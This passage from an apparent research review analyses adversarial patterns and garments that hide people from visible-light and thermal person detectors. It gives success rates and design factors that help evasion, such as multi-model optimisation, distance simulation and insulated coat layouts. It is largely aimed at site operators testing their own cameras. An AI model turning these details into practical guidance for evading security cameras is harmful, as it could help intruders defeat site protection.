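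Optimised patterns lowered AP by 32 to 43 points more than random ones did on the detector used for the design, and by an average of about 37 points more across a range of YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and YOLOv12 models. The optimised arrangement therefore kept most or all of its effect on other recent YOLO models, at least in simulation. A large YOLOv9 model was the most resistant, with a difference of 18 points, which agrees with Bayer and colleagues' results. The study did not test detectors outside the YOLO family or printed clothing.

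| Source | Designed against | Effect on the same detector | Effect on other detectors | Random-pattern result for the other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 texture, retested by Cheng and colleagues | YOLOv2 | AP 36.5 | AP 88.0 on YOLOv3, 75.5 on Faster R-CNN | None |
| Cheng and colleagues' own patch | YOLOv2 | AP 20.1 | AP 32.1 on YOLOv3, 55.0 on Faster R-CNN | None |
| Yan and colleagues | Eight detectors in turn | mAP 0.4 to 28.4 | mAP below 45 in every case | None |
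| *AdvSerial* | YOLO models | 89.7% success on YOLOv2 | 3.8% to 29.9% success on Faster R-CNN, with a conflicting 79.2% | About 6% success on Faster R-CNN |
| *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* | YOLOv10 | AP 32 to 43 points below random | AP about 37 points below random on average | Already subtracted |

### How the tests produce the disagreement

Covering part of a person can by itself lower AP on a second detector too, so a comparison with a random pattern is needed to show how much of the effect transferred. In one of the Voronoi experiments, software pasted optimised squares onto people in COCO photographs, and AP was between 39 and 42. Random squares in the same colours gave an AP of 45, so the optimisation accounted for only two to six points of the drop.

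Yan and colleagues report no comparison with random patches, so readers can't tell how much of the apparent transfer a random patch would also have produced. This omission matters most for their COCO results, because Bayer and colleagues found that patches of random noise had a negligible effect on INRIA but a much larger one on COCO, which they attribute to COCO's greater complexity. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar difference and point to the many incomplete human figures in COCO. When only someone's upper body is visible, a patch on the chest covers much of what the detector could use to recognize them.

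*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested patches designed to fool image classifiers on detectors. The patches alone lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP only from 36.9 to 33.6, while patches combined with image noise lowered it to 20.9. The paper presents the combined result as evidence of transfer, but it doesn't report a result for noise alone, which could account for most of the additional fall. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested transfer in the other direction, from detectors to transformer-based classifiers, and acknowledges that it still needs random-noise and non-adversarial patterns for comparison.

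Even a plain grey patch is not a neutral control. Bayer and colleagues found that all the detectors they tested were sensitive to one shade of mid-grey. They suspect this is because training software often fills empty parts of images with that shade. A study that uses only this grey as its control could overstate the effect of covering the body and so understate the effect of the pattern. Random patterns that match the adversarial pattern's colours, size and position avoid this problem.

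Subtracting the control can also mislead if the detector was already weak. In the Voronoi study, the smallest models scored about 20 points lower than the largest of their family even with random patterns. They had less accuracy to lose, so some showed smaller falls and looked more robust, although they detected fewer people when attacked. A site choosing a detector needs to know its accuracy under attack as well as the size of the fall.

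The test pictures and the patterned area can change the result more than the choice of detector does. When the Voronoi researchers pasted patterns designed for rendered clothing as squares onto COCO photographs, the patterns' advantage over random ones shrank to between four and seven points, even though the target detector was the same. Two papers could therefore report very different transfer for the same pattern because one covered all the clothes and the other covered a square on the chest.

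How well a pattern transfers also depends on the model used to design it. The older patterns that did so badly in *AdvSerial* were designed on YOLOv2, a 2017 model, and tested on detectors from 2023 to 2025. The Voronoi patterns were designed on a recent model and tested on closely related ones. If a site tests its cameras only with well-known patterns from 2019, those patterns may fail because they are out of date, and the site could easily conclude that it is safe from newer ones too.

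### What about commercial cameras?

All these results come from detectors that anyone can download. A commercial camera may run a closed model that the vendor has tuned to its lens, mounting height and usual scenery. That model may be a retrained version of a public one, in which case patterns could transfer to it better than expected for a closed model. Even *AdvSerial*, which filmed with a Hikvision security camera, analysed the footage with public detectors and did not test the camera's own analytics.

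The Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* is one of the few public tests of a camera's own alert. A writer set up an Imou consumer camera to send a phone notification whenever it detected a person, then walked past it in ordinary clothes and in several commercial garments. Every garment from two of the sellers evaded the alert, but the same clothes did not evade a separate program that recognised body poses. The review shows that evading a finished product is possible, but it involved only one tester. It also did not test garments with ordinary loud patterns, so it provides little evidence about whether the sellers' designs caused the missed alerts.

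A better-known claim dates from August 2026, when the security specialist Bill Swearingen presented his noRecognition project at the Def Con conference. *An "invisible" car?* (Cluley, 2026) describes patterns that defeat the algorithms built into surveillance cameras. According to TechSpot's narrower account, Swearingen had beaten all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried, including software used in systems associated with the camera makers Flock and Axon. A test of the software alone doesn't establish that the finished product would fail.

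One pattern did not necessarily beat all 11 models. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East, in *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*, that he could defeat any single model he had tested but was still looking for one pattern that worked across many. His account gives no error rates. The security writer Schneier, in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, argues that there is no reason to trust such clothing without serious testing.

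Vendors and site operators could run that testing on their own cameras, with the software and settings they normally use. People would need to cross the scene repeatedly wearing ordinary clothes, random patterns, and optimised patterns in the same colours as the random ones, while testers counted alarms. The optimised patterns should be made against several recent public models, because a camera that detects people wearing a pattern made against one model may still miss people wearing a pattern made against another.

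## How much of the effect survives outside the laboratory?

An adversarial pattern usually works less well in physical use than in simulation because printing, folds, distance, lighting and the camera all change how it appears to the detector. The loss varies too much between tests for a fixed correction to convert simulated success rates into real ones.

At one extreme, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett et al., 2022) reports that printed patches placed in a desert were "entirely ineffective" against detectors for aerial and satellite images, and suggests that the real-world threat might be overstated. That conclusion does not hold for people filmed at close range, because the garments described earlier hid people in most frames of real video. Much of the difference is probably due to how much of the pattern's detail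 reaches the detector.

### Before the light reaches the lens

Printers replace the most vivid colours with the nearest ones their inks can make, so two colours that contrast strongly in the file may look almost alike on cloth. This weakens any effect that depended on the contrast.

Folds in clothing hide some parts of a pattern and shift others. In *DAP*, Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023) simulated creased clothing on photographs of pedestrians. Against the small detector YOLOv3-tiny, the success rate of an older, natural-looking pattern fell from 90% to 31%, while that of their own pattern, designed for creases, fell from 93% to 85%. Cheng and colleagues suggest in *DePatch* that the parts of many patterns depend on one another, so losing one part weakens the others.

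The *DAP* pattern lost more of its effect on a real T-shirt. When one person wore it about three metres from a camera, the reported success rate against YOLOv3-tiny was 65%. The abstract gives this figure alongside a digital rate of 82%, but the digital figure is for a different detector, YOLOv7. The digital rate against YOLOv3-tiny was 93%, so the loss was about 28 points. Even this comparison is rough, because the digital rate comes from the fall in AP and the physical rate from annotated video frames.

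A flat pattern also looks narrower as its wearer turns. At 60 degrees from head-on, the pattern and all the shapes on it appear half as wide. Software that pastes patterns into pictures can badly misrepresent the effect of viewing angle. *AdvScene* compared photographs of printed patterns on road signs and household objects with pictures into which software had pasted the same patterns. From less than a metre away and more than 45 degrees off to the side, the pasted patterns succeeded 59.9% of the time and the real ones 0.2%. Almost head-on at the same distance, the real patterns succeeded more often than the pasted ones (62.6% against 50.0%).

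These errors partly cancelled out, so the averages were fairly close, at 51.7% for the pasted patterns and 45.3% for the real ones. A digital test can therefore give a reasonable average and still be useless for a particular camera position. The target was an image classifier, so these rates do not apply to person detectors.

Bright light can erase a pattern because every camera pixel has a maximum value. In an overexposed picture, pale yellow and pale blue both reach the maximum and turn white. Coloured light changes a pattern's colours because cloth can reflect only the light that falls on it. Red areas, for example, look almost black under a blue lamp.

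### Inside the camera

No lens focuses perfectly, and many cameras contain a filter that blurs the picture slightly to prevent false stripes where a fine texture meets the sensor's grid. Each sensor element then averages the light that falls on it, so any detail smaller than the area it covers disappears and leaves only its average colour.

The camera's processor next reduces noise, corrects colours and adjusts contrast, in ways that differ between manufacturers. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) photographed the same scenes with two conventional cameras and four phones. The detector's confidence stayed fairly stable across cameras for people without a pattern but varied considerably for people with one. The 2019 pattern by Thys and colleagues succeeded in 35% of pictures from a Canon camera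 and in none from an iPhone. A pattern designed to withstand different kinds of processing succeeded in 90% to 100% of pictures on every camera, while random noise never succeeded.

Each of those rates comes from only 20 pictures. If 20 independent pictures contained no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. These pictures came in batches of five, so they were not fully independent and the uncertainty is larger.

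Digital tests by Wei and colleagues don't clearly support their description of camera processing as a natural defence against such patterns. The Thys pattern succeeded 20% of the time on the original pictures and 23% to 38% under four simulated processing settings. Random noise also succeeded more often under all four, so part of the increase probably came from the detector performing worse on altered pictures. Processing can change a pattern's effect a great deal, but a site cannot rely on it to weaken the pattern.

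Compression removes more detail. JPEG, the common format for still pictures, divides a picture into small blocks and stores coarse differences within each block more precisely than fine ones. *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (2022) reports that saving patterns as JPEG files lowered their digital success rates by about 2 to 12 points. Cheng and colleagues found that their own pattern held up well under JPEG, which resembles the distortions they simulated when designing it.

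Security video probably degrades a pattern more than either result suggests. Video formats build most frames by adjusting earlier ones, and at low data rates this can smear the texture on a moving person. Compressing a still image once does not reproduce this smearing.

### How many pixels reach the detector?

Distance and resizing both reduce the number of pixels a pattern occupies. A fixed camera with a horizontal view of 90 degrees captures a scene twice as wide as its distance from the camera, so at 5 metres the picture spans 10 metres. If the picture is 1,920 pixels wide, each metre gets 192 pixels. A person 1.75 metres tall is then 336 pixels high, and a chest pattern 40 centimetres wide spans about 77 pixels. If software shrinks the picture to 640 pixels across for the detector, the person is 112 pixels high and the pattern about 26 pixels wide.

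| Distance | Person's height in the camera's picture | Pattern's width in the camera's picture | Person's height after resizing | Pattern's width after resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 336 pixels | 77 pixels | 112 pixels | 26 pixels |
| 20 m | 84 pixels | 19 pixels | 28 pixels | 6 pixels |
| 60 m | 28 pixels | 6 pixels | 9 pixels | 2 pixels |

Distance can weaken the pattern more than it impairs the detector, even though the pattern covers the same share of the body at every distance. A coarse outline may be enough to recognise a person, while the pattern depends on finer detail. At 20 metres the resized pattern is about 6 pixels square. If the software computed it as 300 by 300 pixels, each remaining pixel blends more than 2,000 original pixels. Black and white stripes two centimetres wide would turn almost uniformly grey, because each pixel would cover about three of them.

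Most physical tests have taken place much closer than 20 metres. Yan and colleagues stopped at 1.5 metres, *DAP* used about 3 metres, and two larger studies described below went up to 9 metres. At 9 metres, the resized pattern would still span 14 pixels on the assumed camera, more than twice as many as at 20 metres.

At 60 metres the person is only 9 pixels tall in the resized image, and a detector would probably miss them in any clothes. Operators who need to detect people at that distance would use a narrower lens or a sharper camera, or run the detector on one part of the image at a time. Each of these puts more pixels on the pattern as well as the person. With a 30-degree lens, the pattern spans 8 pixels in the resized image at 60 metres, the same as at 16 metres with the 90-degree lens. A success rate "at 10 metres" therefore means little unless the paper also gives the camera's field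 of view and the size of the image the detector received.

### The same tests in a room and on a computer

*Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) measured the digital-to-physical gap directly by changing one condition at a time in a real scene and making the same change in software. The scene, filmed indoors with webcams, contained a bottle, a cup, a potted plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. The study tested two kinds of printed patch. The first was meant to suppress every detection by YOLOv3 and could be placed anywhere in the scene, while the second had to overlap the object it was meant to hide from YOLOv5.

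The scene-wide patch had a stronger effect in digital tests than in a real room, whatever its size or rotation. In both settings, it kept working when tilted up to about 40 degrees away from the camera but failed when rotated more than about 20 degrees clockwise or counterclockwise. Larger patches worked better.

The overlapping patch lowered YOLOv5's average confidence in the pictured person from 0.70 to 0.19. Turning the patch 30 degrees away from the camera around one axis raised it to between 0.38 and 0.46, and turning it 60 degrees raised it to about 0.6. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, YOLOv5 would usually miss the person at 30 degrees and detect them at 60. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would usually let it detect them at 30 degrees too.

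Changing the light produced a larger gap between the computer and room tests. On the computer, the scene-wide patch worked about equally well at every brightness. In the room, it lost its effect once the picture became overexposed, although dimmer light made little difference. The researchers had fixed the camera's exposure time, and a camera with automatic exposure would avoid some of this overexposure. The printed patch also failed under blue to violet light, but those colours caused no comparable failure on the computer.

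The paper's headline discrepancy of up to 64% comes from one of these coloured-light tests. The detector's mean average precision was 0.40 in the room and roughly 64% lower, at 0.14, in the closest digital imitation. The simulation's error was large under this one unusual lamp, but that does not mean patterns generally lose 64% of their effect in the real world.

Schack and colleagues also varied how much fine detail the picture contained. Below a certain amount, the patch did not affect the detector, which fits the explanation that blur and distance weaken the patch by removing detail. Their evidence on people is weak, though, because they tested only a motionless, flat picture of a person.

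### What happens as people move away

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, by Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), covers many more patterns. The team printed 30 types and photographed them with an iPhone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, from a wide range of angles and at five light levels. AP for people rose from about 60 at 3 metres to about 85 at 9 metres. (The paper gives the range as 0 to 9 metres, but the shortest distance tested was 3 metres.) At 9 metres, the patterns could therefore have lowered AP by at most about 15 points, even if the detector would have scored a perfect 100 without them.

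The patterns were most effective within 30 degrees of head-on. With various defences running, average precision (AP) in that range was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. The patterns were less effective in stronger light. This agrees with the webcam tests and with the results for Xu and colleagues' T-shirt, which worked better indoors than outdoors.

Zheng and colleagues took 540 frames, an average of 18 for each type of pattern. Three distances and five light levels make 15 combinations before counting angles, so the study can show trends across patterns but very little about any single one. Site operators have to worry about the pattern that works best outside the laboratory, and an average over 30 types could easily hide it.

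Some of the loss with distance comes from how researchers designed the patterns. When software or distance shrinks a picture, neighbouring colours mix. To limit this, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, built patterns from small areas of uniform colour. In a digital test on YOLOv2, two of these patterns lowered AP to 22 and 16, compared with 25 for the Thys pattern and 92 for random pixels.

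They then placed a screen showing each pattern in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, 2 to 9 metres from the camera. The new patterns lowered the detector's confidence more than the Thys pattern did at most distances. All the optimised patterns tended to weaken with distance, but the results varied erratically. The detector also became less confident about cut-outs with no pattern, so a low score at long range was not always caused by the pattern.

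The cut-outs made it easy to compare patterns fairly, but they also made evasion easier, because a screen doesn't fold and avoids the colour losses of printing. The patterns usually failed when real people turned or moved sideways.

Bagley and colleagues also tested their patterns physically on detectors other than YOLOv2, but write that the results "were not good enough to be reported". In digital tests, the same patterns had lowered the AP of DETR, a transformer detector, to about 50, compared with 78 for random pixels. A physical attack on an unknown detector is weakened both by the transfer to that detector and by the camera. If other teams also leave out their failures, published results make these attacks look more reliable than they are.

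Cheng, Hu and colleagues, in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* (2024), give the best reason not to treat distance as protection. They argue that earlier patterns became less effective at medium and long range mainly because their designers had simulated distance badly. The designers had only shrunk the pattern in software, but images of distant people are also affected by haze, lens blur, and the camera's sharpening and contrast adjustments. After adding these effects to the simulation, the researchers report that their patterns were effective at varying distances against YOLOv5, Deformable DETR and Mask R-CNN.

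These tests used five people and a phone camera at distances up to about 40 metres. Beyond about 41 metres, the detectors did not reliably find people anyway. The team also found that the coarse shapes that work at long range differ from those that work close up, so a single pattern must be a compromise. Distance therefore still makes evasion harder, but probably by less than tests of older patterns suggest.

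### From test footage to a guarded site

Most of these physical tests favored the attacker. They involved only a few cooperative people, many of whom faced a nearby camera. The researchers usually knew the detector they were attacking. Their phones and conventional cameras probably also produced sharper images than compressed security video, and sharper images preserve more of the pattern.

Apart from *AdvSerial*, hardly any of these studies filmed with a dedicated security camera. In slides from October 2024, Wei and colleagues list industrial cameras, including a Hikvision model, and a better simulation of the lens among "future possibilities".

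The weak results at long range could also make a site look safer than it is, because some of its cameras film people from close up. A camera above a door or gate may film people from 3 to 5 metres away, well within the range where printed patterns have worked. An operator who tests only the long-range perimeter cameras would learn little about the closer ones.

The tests described here used colour pictures, so they also do not show how well the patterns work at night. Many security cameras switch to black-and-white infrared in the dark, and two inks that contrast strongly in daylight can look the same in infrared. A pattern could therefore lose most of its effect at night.

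## Can thermal cameras be evaded as well?

Researchers have also hidden people from thermal person detectors by using patterns of warm and cold areas instead of printed colours. A thermal camera records the long-wave infrared radiation (roughly 8 to 14 micrometres) that every object gives off because of its warmth. The camera therefore needs no light, and at night a person usually stands out as a bright figure against cooler ground.

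Unlike a thermal camera, an ordinary security camera in black-and-white night mode records near-infrared light, which is just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. People and fences give off practically none of this light at everyday temperatures, so the camera needs a lamp, often a ring of LEDs around the lens. The picture shows reflected light, as a daytime picture does, so results from thermal cameras do not apply to night mode.

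### What a thermal camera measures

The radiation from a surface depends on its temperature and on its emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that describes how readily the material radiates. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power per square metre, over all wavelengths, as

j = ε σ T⁴

where ε is the emissivity, T is the temperature in kelvin and σ is a constant. With equal emissivities, a jacket at 25 °C (298 K) radiates about 15% more than ground at 15 °C (288 K).

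Most dyes and fabrics have similar, high emissivities, so a red square and a blue square at the same temperature appear as the same grey to a thermal camera. Sunlight can make them look different, because some colours absorb more heat than others. *CDUPatch* (2025) uses this effect, choosing colours that also produce a pattern in the thermal image. The effect presumably fades after dark.

Materials with different emissivity can also form a pattern, since polished metal looks much colder than cloth at the same temperature. Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *MEC-Patch* that such patterns are more dependable than heated ones, because wind and sun change a surface's temperature but hardly change its emissivity. In simulated snow, desert and night-time city scenes, their vehicle patterns defeated five detectors in 53.5% to 59.0% of cases, compared with at most 1.4% for random patches.

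The argument is weaker than it looks, because the law above leaves out reflection. A surface with low emissivity acts as a mirror for heat and sends the camera radiation from its surroundings. If two materials have the same temperature T and reflect surroundings at temperature Tₛ, the difference between them is

Δj = (ε₁ − ε₂) σ (T⁴ − Tₛ⁴)

which is zero when the object is exactly as warm as its surroundings. Huang and colleagues assume that the object is warmer. That is reasonable for a person on a cool night, but less so on a hot afternoon.

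### Low contrast or the wrong shape

An intruder could try to match their surface temperature to the background. This would hide them from human operators as well as software, but it is hard to do. A resting body gives off about 100 watts, and insulation only delays the heat's escape. The face and hands are difficult to cover, and the background temperature changes as the person walks from cold grass to a sun-warmed wall.

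Nearly all the research takes another approach, leaving the person visible but breaking up the pattern of warm and cold areas that a detector recognises as a body. *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (2022) compared a garment insulated all over with one insulated in a computed pattern. The patterned garment reduced YOLOv3's AP by 64.6%, while the fully insulated one reduced it by only 22.8%, probably because a cold body with a warm head still has a human outline. However, the fully insulated garment did not match the background temperature, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well true heat camouflage would work.

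A person in a patterned garment may still look human to an operator, who can recognise a head, legs and a walking motion around the odd cold areas. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* calculates its success rates from images in which every wearer was marked by hand, so people could evidently find the figures, although those marking them knew whom to look for. An operator may have no reason to look at the screen if the detector raises no alarm.

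### From a board of bulbs to a coat

*Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2021) seems to describe the first physical attack on a thermal person detector. People held a board of small bulbs in front of their bodies. Because heat spreads, each bulb appeared as a blurred spot, and the software could choose only where the spots went. This restriction made the attack weaker. In simulation, the pattern of spots reduced YOLOv3's AP by 64.1%, compared with 74.6% for a pattern with freely chosen pixels.

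In the real-world test, actors walked the same routes with the bulb board, with a blank board and with no board, at 3 to 15 metres from the camera. The bulbs reduced AP by about 20 points more than the blank board did, a modest effect.

The same group then replaced the bulbs with insulation, which creates cold areas without power and can surround the body. Its 2022 garment carried the insulation on the outside and looked strange. The later design in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* hides the insulation inside an ordinary-looking coat. The group computed the coat's pattern on a 3D model of a person, covered with real thermal photographs to make the simulation resemble what the camera records. In the main tests of both garments, volunteers turned on the spot 3, 5 and 7 metres from the camera.

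| Study and measure | Ordinary clothes | Blank or random control | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, fall in YOLOv3's AP | Baseline | 14.9% (blank board) | 34.5% |
| *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, fall in YOLOv3's AP | 4.0% | 28.3% (random pattern) | 64.6% |
| *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, ASR on YOLOv9, indoors | 7.1% | 26.5% (random pattern) | 80.1% |
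| The same coat, outdoors | 8.4% | 23.0% (random pattern) | 76.9% |

Random insulation accounts for part of the coat's effect, but the optimised layout adds about 54 points both indoors and outdoors. This is strong evidence that the layout matters, at least against the detector the group designed it for.

The coat did much worse against other detectors, with success rates of 50.1% on YOLOv8 and 18.6% on the transformer DINO. The study gives no random-pattern results for these detectors, so a random pattern might have done as well as the coat on DINO. A coat designed against three other detectors together had success rates of 68.3% on YOLOv8 and 57.3% on DINO. Not knowing the site's exact model would therefore hinder an intruder less than the single-detector results suggest.

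*Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) starts from the idea that thermal patterns should use smooth, broad shapes instead of fine texture. It reports a 92.59% success rate for cold patches in physical tests and strong transfer between detectors in digital tests.

### Fooling visible and thermal detectors together

Pairing a thermal camera with an ordinary one makes evasion harder, because a pattern designed for one sensor may not affect the other. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, addressed this by optimising a patch's outline, which both cameras can record. The patch looks pale in the ordinary picture and cold in the thermal one. They optimised the outline for one pedestrian at a time, using only the two detectors' confidence scores.

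An attack counted as a success only if both detectors missed the person. In simulation, the optimised outlines succeeded 73% of the time, while circles, squares, rectangles and triangles averaged about 5%. The physical tests used YOLOv3 and about 200 video frames for each condition.

| Change from the standard test | Both detectors missed the person |
|---|---|
| None (indoors, standing, facing the camera at 4 m) | 73.5% |
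| Distance of 6 m | 71.0% |
| Turned 15 degrees | 67.0% |
| Sitting | 61.5% |
| Outdoors | 57.0% |
| Turned 30 degrees | 46.5% |

Each row represents about 20 seconds of video, so differences of a few points mean little. The loss at 30 degrees is large enough to take seriously, and a later version that simulated turning did much better.

*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, November 2025) presents a garment that looks like an ordinary black T-shirt until its wearer activates it with heat. The heat reveals a coloured pattern for visible-light cameras and creates a pattern of warm shapes for thermal cameras. The pattern began to emerge after 30 seconds and was complete within 50.

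Long and colleagues report a success rate above 80% in physical tests in several surveillance settings, including a room, a shopping mall and a street. They give only an overall figure and example pictures, so readers cannot tell how the rate differed between thermal and visible-light cameras. Their digital results suggest that the difference was large. Depending on the detector, the patches succeeded 80% to 89% of the time on one thermal dataset, compared with 38% to 54% on a visible-light one.

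A rate above 80% on real visible-light video would therefore be far better than the simulation result, whereas most studies find that attacks do worse in the real world than in simulation. The team made garments only from the ten patterns that did best digitally, which could explain part of the difference. The thermal camera may also have contributed more to the overall figure than the visible-light camera did.

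The shirt reportedly worked up to 30 metres away and at angles of up to 35 degrees. Beyond 30 metres it became less effective against the visible detector but still worked against the thermal one. Lenses differ between studies, so these distances are hard to compare with those in other tests.

The ability to switch the pattern on may matter more than the exact success rate. Dela Cruz and colleagues point out that a system can appear reliable while someone observes it but fail once the wearer activates the garment. A test that only checks whether cameras detect people arriving at the gate would miss this.

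### Heat, wind, distance and power

Hot weather weakens insulated patterns. According to *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, the coat's insulated areas come close to body temperature when the air is above about 30 °C, so the pattern becomes faint. A site cannot rely on this for protection, because people also contrast less with the background on such days, and the detector may miss them even in ordinary clothes. Heat could be a bigger problem for the switchable shirt, because it changes colour at around 30 °C and strong sun might reveal the pattern before the wearer wants it.

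Wind brings every surface closer to air temperature. As a rough guide, a warm surface loses about 10 watts per square metre in still air for each degree it is above air temperature, and perhaps 30 watts in a fresh breeze. A heater that supplies 200 watts per square metre could therefore keep a surface 20 degrees above air temperature on a calm night, but less than 7 degrees above it in the breeze. Wind should also weaken insulated patterns, because it cools the bare cloth between the insulated areas.

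The coat's success rate was between 74.6% and 78.1% in sun, cloud and fog, but it was not tested in wind or rain. Over five hours of wear, the rate fell from 83.2% to 77.8%. Crossing the arms lowered it much more, from 81.1% to 60.8% for a standing person, because the arms covered much of the pattern.

Distance seems to be a stricter limit. The 2022 garment succeeded more than 80% of the time between 3 and 7 metres, and the later coat more than 78% between 3 and 8 metres, and both success rates fell quickly beyond those distances. The researchers explain that the pattern becomes too small in the picture, but that may not be the whole reason. The camera's picture was 480 pixels high, so a person who just fitted into it at 3 metres would still have been 180 pixels tall at 8 metres. The group simulated distances of only 2.5 to 5 metres when it computed the coat's pattern, so a pattern designed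 for longer distances might work from further away. However, thermal cameras usually have fewer pixels than ordinary ones, so they record less of a pattern's detail at the same distance and field of view.

Power is a smaller obstacle. The whole bulb board used no more than 22 watts, which batteries can easily supply, and insulation uses none.

### Separate or fused detectors

How much a second sensor helps depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose that a coat defeats the thermal detector 80% of the time and that the visible detector misses its wearer 5% of the time, independently. If either detector can raise the alarm, both miss the person in only 4% of cases. If both must detect the person, as a site might require to reduce nuisance alarms, an attacker needs to fool only one sensor, and the person goes unreported in 81% of cases.

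Wei and colleagues and Long and colleagues optimised their patterns against separate visible and thermal detectors. A fused detector feeds the visible and thermal pictures into one network, which can use one to make up for what is missing in the other. Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, tested three earlier patterns designed for both sensors, including *CDUPatch*, on detectors that receive both pictures. On a pedestrian dataset, the patterns succeeded in only 16% to 31% of cases. Fusion may partly explain these low rates, but the tests were digital and their set-up differed from the original ones, so the rates do not measure how much fusion helps.

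The same study raised success on that dataset to between 57% and 74% with a method that no garment could reproduce. Besides adding a patch, software cut the person out of the thermal picture and pasted them back slightly to one side, so the two pictures no longer matched. In a separate test on vehicles, adding this shift raised success from 44.2% to 60.2%.

The shift represents a mismatch that can occur when something moves and the two cameras have different exposure times or frame rates. The site controls these settings and an intruder normally would not, so operators of fused systems should check their cameras' alignment and timing, and test with moving people. They could also keep each camera's separate detections, because it is a warning sign when only one camera detects a person, and a single fused score may hide this.

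## Would a human observer notice adversarial clothing?

Most people would notice the early adversarial patterns at once if they were looking. The software that produced them was designed to lower a detector's score, with no requirement that the patterns look ordinary. Its smoothness term also removed fine speckle, which left large, blurred areas of strong colour. An intruder wearing one might evade the detector and still attract the attention of guards and employees on the way in.

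Researchers have responded by restricting what a pattern may look like. A restriction cannot make the best available pattern more effective, because it removes candidates and adds none. But no search method is sure to find the best pattern, so a good search among natural-looking patterns can match a poor search among all patterns. The published losses in effectiveness therefore vary widely.

### What a natural look costs

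Designers can make a pattern look natural by taking it from an image generator, a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. Software adjusts the list instead of the pixels until the picture, often of an animal, also lowers the detector's score. In *Patch of Invisibility*, Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023) adjusted about 120 numbers this way, instead of nearly 200,000 pixel values.

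Generators tend to produce realistic pictures only from inputs close to the ones they were trained on. Guesmi and colleagues tested this on YOLOv3-tiny, setting its mAP without a patch at 100. Patches from a generator held close to its usual range of inputs lowered mAP to 23.4. Giving the generator more freedom lowered it to 13.2, but the patches began to look unrealistic.

Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, made a natural-looking patch with a diffusion model, a newer kind of generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step to match a text description. On YOLOv2, the patch lowered mAP to 11.6, compared with 2.7 for the loud pattern by Thys and colleagues and 62.7 for an unoptimised picture, so it kept most of the loud pattern's effect. The gap between the two patches was larger on other models. Averaged over nine detectors, mAP was 41.2 with the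 natural patch and 19.9 with the loud one.

Guesmi and colleagues designed their own pattern without a generator. Their software adjusts pixels directly but penalizes differences from a chosen picture, such as a photograph of a dog. Removing the penalty made the pattern stronger but turned it into conspicuous noise. The choice of picture affected the pattern's strength much more than the penalty did, with mAP ranging from 6.5 to 42.7 across three picture subjects.

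| Source and detector | Loud or less restricted pattern | Natural-looking pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Guesmi and colleagues, generator, YOLOv3-tiny | mAP 13.2 | mAP 23.4 |
| Guesmi and colleagues, similarity penalty, YOLOv3-tiny | mAP 2.5 | mAP 6.5 |
| Lin and colleagues, diffusion model, YOLOv2 | mAP 2.7 | mAP 11.6 |
| Lapid and colleagues, older generator patch, YOLOv3-tiny | AP 8.4 | AP 16.9 |

The last row compares the Thys pattern with a natural-looking patch that Yu-Chih-Tuan Hu and colleagues made with a generator in 2021. Lapid and colleagues ran the same comparison on four other detectors and found that the more conspicuous pattern was not always more effective. The natural patch was weaker on two more YOLO models, about equal on a DETR transformer and stronger on SSD, where it lowered AP to 35.9, compared with 43.7 for the Thys pattern.

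For whole garments, researchers have mostly limited the pattern to camouflage colours and shapes, because camouflage is already common in everyday clothes. Hu and colleagues' 2023 design had a setting that controlled how freely the software could place the colours. More freedom raised the success rate, but with complete freedom the pattern no longer looked much like camouflage, so they chose an intermediate setting. Wang and colleagues measured a simulated success rate of 73.6% for that camouflage against YOLOv5, about 23 points below the loud 2022 texture, although their own camouflage did about as well as that texture.

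### How researchers measure "natural"

In rating studies, people consistently find the newer patterns more natural, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the question they are asked. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 crowd workers judged whether single pictures were "natural and realistic". In *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* (2020), people marked the pictures in which they detected a synthetic patch. Lin and colleagues showed raters examples of what they meant by "naturalistic", then asked them to label each patch natural or unnatural. Lapid and colleagues defined naturalness as "how authentic the image appears" and had raters score it from 1 to 7.

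| Study | Raters | What the score means | Loud early pattern | Natural-looking pattern | Ordinary picture or clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Camouflage* | 130 | Judged natural and realistic | 19.0% | 80.7% | Not reported |
| *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* | 102 answer sheets | Patch reported | 93.6% | 37.0% | 12.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | 93 | Mean rating of a T-shirt, 1 to 7 | Below 4.89 | 4.89 | 5.05 and 6.08 |
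| Lin and colleagues | 114 | Judged natural | 2.6% | 69.3% | 99.99% |
| Lapid and colleagues | 40 | Mean rating, rescaled to 0 to 100 | 14.6 | 72.3 | Not reported |

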